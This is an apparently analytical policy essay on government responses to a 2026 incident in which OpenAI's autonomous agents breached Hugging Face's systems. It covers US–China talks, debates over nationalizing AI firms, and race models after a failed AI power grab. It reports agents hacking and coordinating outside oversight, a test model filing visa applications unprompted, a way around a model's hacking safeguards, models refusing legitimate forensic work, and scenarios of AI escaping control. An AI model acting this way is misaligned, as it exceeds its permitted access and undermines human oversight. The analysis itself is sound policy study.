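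Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. It extends a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump said he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, from Realitatea.

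Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also adopted a joint declaration at Shenzhen. Realitatea lists its topics as strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, but not AI. Putin said the three broadly agreed that security threats from AI needed attention. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council in Washington, told VOA that governments still lacked concrete accounts of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. He expected deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider.

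### How China read the summer

Chinese officials spoke mostly about keeping AI under human control, a phrase that can cover an accident in an American laboratory without naming it. At the White House in September, Xi said the two largest AI powers were responsible for ensuring human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen, urging the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks, Xinhua reported.

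Commentators saw the talks more in terms of rivalry. In late July Asia Times summarized Chinese state media and analysts who believed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks, and thought this would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

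Chinese commentators had been making the same argument about American export controls for years, and it does not depend on the breach. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) had also been optimistic about long-term cooperation in May, before the breach. Neither the official nor the academic statements are evidence that China's leaders had suddenly concluded that AI could give someone a decisive advantage, but they also reveal little about what officials thought privately. If an American company's agents could spend days inside another firm's systems unnoticed, the obvious questions for a security ministry are whether they could do the same in China and whether China's own agents could do it in return.

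### Signs of a race

The day after the dialogue was announced, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, he told other Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but conceded that it had some bad elements that needed watching.

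None of this was new. In May, two months before the breach, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. American limits on chip sales long predate July, though the government has allowed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Before the trip, he had told the same American audience that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

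The clearest argument for racing that drew on the breach came from the senators who complained about the June suspension. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, American models refused to help with much of the forensic work, presumably because it looked like hacking, so the company had to rely on a Chinese model. The senators also noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the government suspended Anthropic's models. They warned that customers at home and abroad might turn to Chinese AI if they came to see American models as unreliable.

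The same incident gave some lawmakers a reason to demand more control over AI companies and others a reason to worry about too much control. The senators wanted American models to be dependable enough to sell, and were not asking for a larger weapons programme. The public record contains no clear case of a government starting a new AI programme because of what OpenAI's agents had done.

### Why July drew more attention than earlier attacks

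Hackers had already used AI in serious break-ins. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations, and that the model had done most of the work. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. A few months later, security researchers reported that a hacker had used AI to steal data from Mexican government agencies. Neither case led to anything like the letters, inquiries and pauses of summer 2026.

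The simplest explanation is that a person was behind each of the earlier attacks. Officials could treat the espionage campaign as spying and the Mexican theft as crime, and they already had police, intelligence agencies and laws to deal with both. After July, they had nobody to arrest for giving the order. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Attention therefore turned to the company that had built and tested the agents. The letters fit this explanation, since the complaints in them are mostly about supervision, slow detection and secrecy.

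Nobody ordered Anthropic's three breaches either, so they partly test whether the lack of a human culprit shaped the government response. They drew a letter from 22 members of Congress, compared with 29 for OpenAI, but the coalition of 15 states wrote only to OpenAI. The lack of a human culprit probably explains why lawmakers grouped the two companies together, but it does not explain why the responses differed.

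Hugging Face's conduct may explain some of that difference. The company is well known among software developers, and it announced the attack before it knew who was responsible, so the first news was of an unknown attacker and a police report. OpenAI then had to admit it was responsible. Anthropic came forward about breaches that had attracted little notice when they happened, and by then OpenAI's case was already in the news.

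The scale of the agents' cooperation cannot explain the early reaction, because METR published the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on 26 August, after the states and most of the House members who wrote letters had acted. The figures may have influenced Blumenthal's letter of 9 September, which focused on how widely the agents had coordinated.

Timing also mattered because by July the states were investigating OpenAI, the government had suspended two models, a summit had put AI on the diplomatic agenda, and congressional elections were four months away. Democrats who wanted to regulate AI companies could cite the breach. The same event in July 2025 might have led only to a few articles expressing concern. That is a guess, but it fits Sputnik and AlphaGo, both of which gave people an argument for things they already wanted.

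### What July changed

Officials learned of the breach within days, but the details emerged over several weeks. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were involved, and fuller reports followed five weeks later. In September, Blumenthal complained that the agents' campaign had been wider than OpenAI first disclosed. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the behaviour in May and June without recognizing its significance, much as operators at Natanz saw centrifuges break and blamed human error.

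Almost no one disputed the cause of the attack. Hugging Face attributed it to an autonomous AI agent from the start, and OpenAI confirmed this. After that, people argued about who should answer for the agents. A secret group whose pivotal act had failed would be unlikely to confess so quickly, and a government might spend weeks working out whether a person or a machine had chosen the targets.

It is less clear whether the breach made officials think AI was more powerful. OpenAI presented it that way, calling it a "warning shot" and saying that its agents could now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if nothing stopped them. METR's researchers found that the agents had achieved things together that none could have managed alone. But the agents also misunderstood their own test, got in one another's way and failed to improve their scores. The lawmakers' letters are mainly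 about a company that lost control of its product. None of the official statements describes the breach as evidence that AI could confer a decisive advantage.

Officials drew different lessons depending on their position. State attorneys general and many Democrats in Congress wanted OpenAI to do less, or at least to be more careful. The White House wanted faster development with some checks, and the senators who were worried about Chinese models wanted American models to work better. The breach directly affected few members of the public, so there was little popular pressure for restraint.

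The congressional letters, the 15 states' demand, Alabama's subpoena and much of the tightening inside OpenAI would almost certainly not have happened without the summer's breaches. The same is probably true of the incident channel with China. The dialogue with China, the chip limits and reportedly the FTC inquiry were already under way. The breaches' role in the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force is less clear. Both came within eleven weeks of OpenAI's admission, but Astra's release, the September pause and the approaching elections had given Trump other reasons to act.

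The public record also leaves out whatever governments did in secret. An intelligence agency that wanted agents like OpenAI's would not announce it, and could hide a classified programme inside an existing budget. After Hiroshima, Stalin secretly ordered a crash atomic programme, and someone reading only the Soviet government's public statements in late 1945 might have concluded that it had barely reacted. An AI programme on that scale would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to conceal for long, but a smaller one that used existing models for hacking would need neither.

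## The American debate over nationalizing AI companies

Americans were arguing about state control of AI companies well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By then Senator Bernie Sanders had published a bill to take half the stock of the largest companies, President Trump had talked about acquiring stakes too, and the Commerce Department had driven two Anthropic models off the market. Nobody had attempted a pivotal act, so the debate gives some idea of what moves the US government towards controlling AI companies when there hasn't been one.

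Full nationalization would let the state tell a company's researchers what to build. Softer forms give it less control. As a shareholder without votes, the state gets a share of the profits. As a large customer, it can set conditions on what it buys. As a licensing authority, it can block a product but not order a company to make a different one.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' own managers kept running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize the mills must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither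 gave Truman that power. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, weakest when Congress had opposed it, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. No statute plainly authorizes a president to take over an AI company, so a seizure by decree would start from a weak legal position. Congress could pass such a law, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

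### Powers the government already has

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for war, lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. It also let him requisition property until that power lapsed in 1953. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidize favoured industries. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic raised the prospect of using it against a single AI company (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

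Section 708 of the Act gets less attention but may matter more. It protects competitors from antitrust law when they cooperate under an agreement that the president has initiated. The attorney general must first find that national defence requires the agreement and that nothing less restrictive would do, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Trump has used it for munitions and nuclear energy. It could also help a president combine AI companies in a national programme, or let them slow down together.

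Contracts also give the government influence. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing written for Congress, Harris and Cho describe Anthropic's dispute with the government. The company held one of four Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and wanted to rule out using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do business with it.

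A federal judge permanently blocked the order to contractors on 27 August, finding that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld a second designation, which lets the Pentagon remove the company's products from its own systems. So far, the courts have let the Pentagon choose what it uses but stopped it from cutting Anthropic off from other customers.

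Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns or pays others to produce. Atomic energy is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also covers private work. Congress would need to pass a similar law before officials could classify discoveries that an AI company had funded itself.

The Trump administration has used equity stakes more freely than any other form of state involvement. By late October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to acquire them, at a cost of around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts told Mint that many of the deals were structured in ways whose legal authority was untested. The government's largest holding in the chip industry, 9.9% of Intel, came without a board seat, so a stake of that size need not bring control.

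### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government directly caused the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, although it did not order a complete shutdown. On 12 June, three days after the models' release, the Commerce Department used export rules to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

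Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* cites reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, helped bring the matter to senior officials. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

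National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had appeared to rule out such intervention. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. But the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary review of new models. A clause in the order says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). A writer for Just Security argued that Trump could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

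Export law gave officials another way to keep a model off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that using export law this way turned the voluntary review into de facto licensing. Outsiders have trouble judging this claim because the government had still not published the review framework as of mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

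### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that officials would recognize the power of AI and that some form of government project to build superintelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarizes how he expected this to happen. As AI approached human-level or greater ability, Washington would bring the laboratories and the leading cloud companies into a nominally voluntary consortium for national security reasons. The newsletter doubts that this would happen even if the technology advanced as he expected.

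His deadline has not arrived, so the forecast could still come true. He was right that officials would become more involved as AI improved, but by early December 2026 no consortium existed. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing. The Pentagon had spent months trying to remove one of the leading developers from its systems, whereas the forecast implied that it would draw that developer in.

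The forecast also assumes that officials who grasp how important AI is will want to run it. In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to saying that AI will give the winner a decisive advantage, and he concluded that the government should not hold the companies back. He may not have meant it literally, but a president can believe both that AI will decide the contest with China and that private companies are the best way to win it.

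### Calls for public ownership

Sanders announced his plan on 2 June and published the bill on 18 June. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A public fund would hold half of each company and pay dividends to Americans. The fund's seven board members, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control voting shares and could oppose decisions they thought harmful. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes Sanders saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing.

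David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied that he could see why the idea appealed to people, because the heads of the laboratories had kept saying they would cause massive job losses, which he did not believe. In June he also argued that the companies invited nationalization by comparing their work to nuclear weapons. But he thought public ownership would be worse than the problem. Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'* quotes his warning that a government in charge of AI could use it for censorship and surveillance.

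Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, went further on 8 June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposing equity stakes and profit-sharing as well as outright ownership. He argued that under any of these arrangements, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and he thinks competition is a better way to choose. To address concerns about wealth or safety, he would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

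Thierer was also criticizing his own side. On 5 June Trump had said the government might take direct stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Trump described this as making the public a partner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund.

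On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, which in OpenAI's case would have been worth about $42.6 billion (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A week later Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) described the offer as an attempt to appease Trump, and noted that investors who had attacked President Biden's mostly voluntary AI rules as anti-capitalist were silent about it. A Reuters source said Anthropic had not discussed government ownership. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", but by early December there was no public sign of a deal.

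The journalist Spencer Ackerman made the most radical proposal on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), which called AI a weapon of mass destruction that threatened people's jobs, their freedom and perhaps their lives. Some readers thought he wanted to rescue the owners with public money. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) explained that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. That would be very hard to do lawfully, because the Act currently has no clause for confiscating a company and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

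The companies, meanwhile, were asking for regulation. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government authority to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called this an attempt to write rules that only giants could afford. Congress had passed no new AI law since Amodei's first appeal in September. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that Democrats, who take control in January, thought action on AI was needed (Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026)).

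### What drove the calls

| Date in 2026 | Proposal or action | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February | Pentagon threatens, then blacklists, Anthropic | The company's limits on military use |
| April–June | White House considers licensing, settles for voluntary review | Mythos's hacking ability |
| 2–18 June | Sanders proposes a 50% public stake | Jobs, wealth, public control |
| 5 June–2 July | Trump and Altman suggest smaller stakes | Sharing wealth, easing political pressure |
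| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way round safeguards against hacking |
| October | Super Intelligence Force calls incident reporting a duty | Misbehaviour by AI models |
| 30 October | Ackerman calls for seizure | Danger, jobs, distrust of the owners |
| 30 November | Amodei asks for power to block training | Fear of losing control of AI |

Most calls for ownership were about money and jobs. Moves to control releases followed claims about what AI models could do, above all Anthropic's announcement in April about an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was limiting access to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Thierer dates two waves of nationalization talk to the release of ChatGPT and the Mythos announcement. In both cases, companies had shown or described what their systems could do, and nobody had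 been attacked.

Incidents led to a narrower kind of control than nationalization. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which found no mention of penalties. One incident under discussion involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted 19 visa applications through the State Department's public website in August.

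The breaches may still have made drastic proposals sound more reasonable by the autumn. Ackerman does not give them a special role in explaining his column, which he says came out of several books he had read that summer, none of which proposed nationalization. Amodei's request was not entirely new, since Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. The summer's events probably made the company more willing to accept limits on training as well.

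### If a company had tried to seize power

A failed pivotal act would give the state a motive that was missing from the 2026 debate. Sanders wants the public to share in an industry's success, and Hegseth wanted a supplier to accept his terms, but officials who had just stopped a company from disabling its rivals would be protecting the government's own authority. In September, Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they were free to slow down without Washington's permission, and that liability for damage and customers who dislike unpredictable models already gave them reasons to be careful (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). Officials could reply that a group expecting to end all competition would have little reason to worry about lawsuits or customers.

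The steel ruling would probably restrain a president less in such a case. Truman's opponents were companies in a pay dispute. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against him, accepted that a president may have extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress has not laid down a procedure. The government might not need that power at first, because police with a warrant could arrest the leaders and take the servers. A warrant would let officials hold the AI as evidence but not run it, which would require the owners' consent or a new law.

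Congress can act quickly after an attack. Within ten weeks of 11 September 2001, it passed a law replacing the private companies that screened airline passengers with federal employees. This was a limited nationalization, in which Congress took over the job that seemed to have failed and left the airlines in private hands. After a failed AI operation, it might similarly seize the guilty company, or put federal staff in charge of security at every laboratory, and leave the other developers privately owned. Those developers would have good reason to insist that they were different, and the government would need their engineers' help to understand what had happened.

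### Would state control speed up a race or slow it?

Aschenbrenner's consortium is meant to develop AI faster by combining chips and researchers that now belong to competitors, and public money could pay for projects too risky for private investors. China's leaders would probably see a single American programme run for national security as a reason to expand their own. State control could also remove limits that companies set for themselves. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons, which a laboratory under Hegseth's command could not have done.

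The opposite argument starts from the companies' complaint that none of them can safely stop alone. Amodei says only a law can make everyone comply. A government that owned every American laboratory could halt them all with one order. For anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, Thierer's prediction that political management would stifle innovation is also a reason to favour state control. Secrecy could slow the work further. The June directive shut foreign employees out of Anthropic's own models, and a classified programme would probably exclude many of the same people permanently.

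Putting the companies under one owner would end the race among them, but the government would still be competing with China and would face the same temptation to hurry. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on who was in charge. Trump has promised never to stifle AI's growth, so state control under him would more likely speed up the work. Even under Sanders's bill, the president would choose the members of the board that is supposed to let the public say no.

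## How far these cases apply to a failed AI operation

None of the earlier events was a failed pivotal act, so their value as evidence depends on how many features they would share with one. The table gives short answers to the five questions for seven of these events.

| Event | Who saw it, and when? | Traced to the technology? | Raised estimates of its power? | More of it or less? | Did governments do anything extra? |
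|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Governments, within hours | Yes | Yes, above all in Moscow | More, alongside plans for control | Yes, the Soviet crash programme |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Governments and voters, within hours | Yes | Little among officials, much among voters | More | Probably, NASA in 1958 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Foreign governments, after two days | Yes | No, only of its danger | Safer use, not less | Yes, two treaties |
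| Stuxnet, 2010 | Iran, after about a year | Yes | Among the public more than specialists | More | Partly, Iran's cyber council and attacks abroad |
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Governments, at once | Yes | Yes, in China | More | Perhaps, a stronger AI plan |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Governments and investors, within days | Yes | Of China's ability more than AI's | More | Little |
| OpenAI agents' breach, 2026 | Officials, within days | Yes | Unclear | Both | Yes, state demands and an incident channel |

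People noticed every event in the table and traced it to the technology. Unnoticed events rarely become famous examples, so the table probably makes noticing and tracing look easier than they are. Nobody in Iran recognized Stuxnet for about a year, and a secret AI operation that failed quietly might never be discovered.

When an event showed what a technology could do for its owner, governments mostly wanted more of it. Chernobyl showed only danger. The agents' breach is the only case here that showed some of both danger and power, and four months of public record are weak evidence of what a larger breach would do.

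The clearest changes came where governments already had programs or people they could build on. Stalin had Kurchatov's laboratory, Eisenhower had an aviation agency that could become the core of NASA, and Iran had hackers. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so either could respond quickly.

### What sets a failed AI operation apart

Hiroshima, Sputnik and AlphaGo worked, so rivals knew they were worth copying. A failed operation shows both how far the group got and what stopped it, and some governments may be more reassured by what stopped it than alarmed by how far it got. Governments may also be unable to tell what happened. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on the dangers of competition over AGI, commissioned by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's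 Perry World House. In it, Karl Mueller warns that a large physical attack on an AI project would be obvious, but that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden.

Officials might therefore blame the wrong party. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. An official who shared their view and saw a chip factory burn would probably suspect a foreign government before a private company.

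If the attacker turned out to be a company, its own government could arrest the leaders. Foreign governments could not, and they would have to guess whether that government had known about the operation. If it seized the company, they could become more suspicious. Kreps describes the security dilemma, in which a state takes a step for its own protection and others, unable to tell defence from preparation for attack, assume the worst. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's secrets to tell them apart. Beijing would struggle to tell whether the American government was holding a captured AI as evidence or using it.

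An AI operation would probably also show danger and power together. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two are hard to separate. AI could give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and that speed would leave little time to learn how to control it. An official who becomes more confident that AI can give a state decisive power therefore has more reason to fear losing control of it. Nuclear weapons had no such link, because a more powerful bomb was no more likely to act against its owner's orders.

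Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it. This makes states careless about AI escaping control, but it also gives them less reason to attack one another's AI projects. A visible AI power grab, even a failed one, would weaken this complacency. Officials might then take safety more seriously and also start planning preventive strikes, a response that is neither a race nor restraint.

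Finally, other governments might steal the method. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and still needed four years and a uranium industry to build one. Much of what makes an AI system work is in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief can copy those. Katzke and Futerman think skilled state hackers might get them despite strict security. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop such attackers. After a failed operation, police, intelligence agencies and outside experts would handle the system, which would give spies more people to approach.

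Rendall and colleagues also quote a suggestion that an AI resisting its owners could send its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose. But a government that received or stole a model would still need chips to run it. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that follow the leader, and an operation that had destroyed many of the world's chips would tighten that limit.

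### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are made up. They show how the steps of the argument fit together and are not a forecast.

Suppose a government gives a probability *p* of 0.2 to the claim that AI can confer decisive power. Then somebody's AI burns several chip factories before defenders stop it. The government thinks that a partial success like this has a 0.3 chance of happening if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule used earlier for Sputnik, gives the new probability:

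(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6

If investigators instead catch the group before its AI has done anything, the government might put the chances of such an early catch at 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, reasoning that a really powerful system would have helped its owners hide. The probability that the claim is true then becomes 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13.

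This step assumes that officials have traced the event to AI and that they revise their beliefs consistently. It depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is six to one for the partial success and may be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance, which lets a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a strategic monopoly, which leaves rivals entirely at its mercy. Burning factories would be good evidence that AI could provide subnuclear dominance, but weaker evidence that it could provide a monopoly. If officials wanted evidence of a monopoly, they might put the second likelihood at 0.15, and *p* would rise only to about 0.33.

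The next step turns the belief into a decision. Let *q* be the chance of losing control of the AI, and let the value of racing be:

*p*[(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × 100] − 20

Racing lowers the government's payoff by 20 whatever happens. If AI can confer decisive power, the government also gains 100 by keeping control of it or loses 100 by losing control. If AI cannot, the government loses only the 20. Staying out is worth 0 if no rival races. If a rival does race, a government that stays out loses 30*p* on average, because it loses 30 only if the rival can gain decisive power. The formula assumes that a government that races beats its rivals, that losing control is exactly as bad as keeping it is good, and that officials care only about the average result.

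| Situation | *p* | *q* | Value of racing | Value of staying out while a rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.20 | 0.1 | −4 | −6 |
| Group caught before any effect | 0.13 | 0.1 | −9.6 | −3.9 |
| Partial success, AI seems to have obeyed | 0.60 | 0.1 | 28 | −18 |
| Partial success, AI seems to have escaped control | 0.60 | 0.4 | −8 | −18 |

At first, racing is worthwhile for the government only if a rival is racing. A partial success raises the value of racing from −4 to 28, so the government races whatever its rival does. If the same event also raises the estimated chance of losing control from 0.1 to 0.4, the value falls to −8, and the government stays out as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it races too, because −8 is better than the −18 it would get by staying out. The government is unwilling to race whatever its rival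 does only if the group is caught early.

A government that believes more strongly in AI's power will also accept more danger. With a rival racing, the government in the example races as long as *q* is below 0.15 when *p* is 0.2, and below about 0.48 when *p* is 0.6. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

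### What the result depends on

The treatment of the rival is the weakest part of the example. It assumes that a government that races is sure to win, and that one that stays out is unharmed by its rival's accidents. Suppose instead that two racers each have an even chance of winning, that the loser gives up 30, that everyone loses 100 if either racer loses control of its AI, and that a second racer does not make an accident more likely. After the partial success, with *q* at 0.4, racing is worth −31.4 and staying out −34.8, so racing is still better, but narrowly. Before the operation, racing is worth −15.7 and staying out −7.4. In this version, the government would have stayed out before the operation but races after it.

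As in the two-developer game described earlier, fear of an accident does less to prevent a race here because a government cannot avoid the accident by staying out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same in a more general model of two countries, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses a careful baseline programme or a faster one that neglects safety, and if either hurries, both suffer a shared harm *c*. Mutual restraint can hold only if *c* is larger than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* is the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country beats a hurrying one. A failed operation could raise both *c* and *A*, so it might make restraint more or less likely.

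Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Careful development can be better than hurrying in the rounds when AGI does not arrive, which helps to sustain restraint. Suppose a country would gain 10 by hurrying in the round when AGI arrives and lose 2 by hurrying in any other round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the expected gain from hurrying is 1 and the expected loss is 1.8, so the country is better off developing carefully. If the chance is 30%, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 1.4, so it is better off hurrying. An operation that convinced officials that AGI was close could therefore start a race even if it did not change their views on AGI's power and danger.

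Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a ban on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Each state either pauses completely or races with a 15% chance of disaster. They find that a mutual pause becomes stable when officials think losing control is bad enough relative to the value of winning safely, and that greater certainty that superintelligence is possible pushes states towards racing.

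The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest. With moderate uncertainty (0.2 on the paper's scale), a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 0.76 times as bad as winning is good. With low uncertainty (0.1), losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad. A state will pause while its rival races only if losing control is about 2.2 times as bad as winning is good in the first case, and 8.9 times in the second. A failed operation that removed this much doubt would therefore roughly double the threshold for a stable mutual pause. However, the paper uses the uncertainty parameter to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and in the formulas the same parameter also determines how much a small lead affects who wins. An operation that proved AI's power without revealing which country was ahead might not reduce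 the parameter much.

How bad disaster would be compared with how good winning would be also matters a great deal. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, gives the same break-even point as the two-developer game. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make a joint pause stable. Raising the loss from 100 to 900 in the worked example makes racing worth −20 at *q* = 0.1, however strongly officials believe in AI's power. A commenter on the essay pointed out that leaders might also value winning far more than the essay assumes, since a friendly superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

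Other modellers doubt that a greater danger would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each side starts to race once AGI is valuable enough. The size of the possible catastrophe does not change that threshold, only whether racing is worthwhile after counting the expected cost of ruin. A worse catastrophe therefore widens what the paper calls the suicide region, the range of AGI values at which both sides race against their own interest. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains that the whole world shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. The result follows from assuming that each side expects the other to strike first. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

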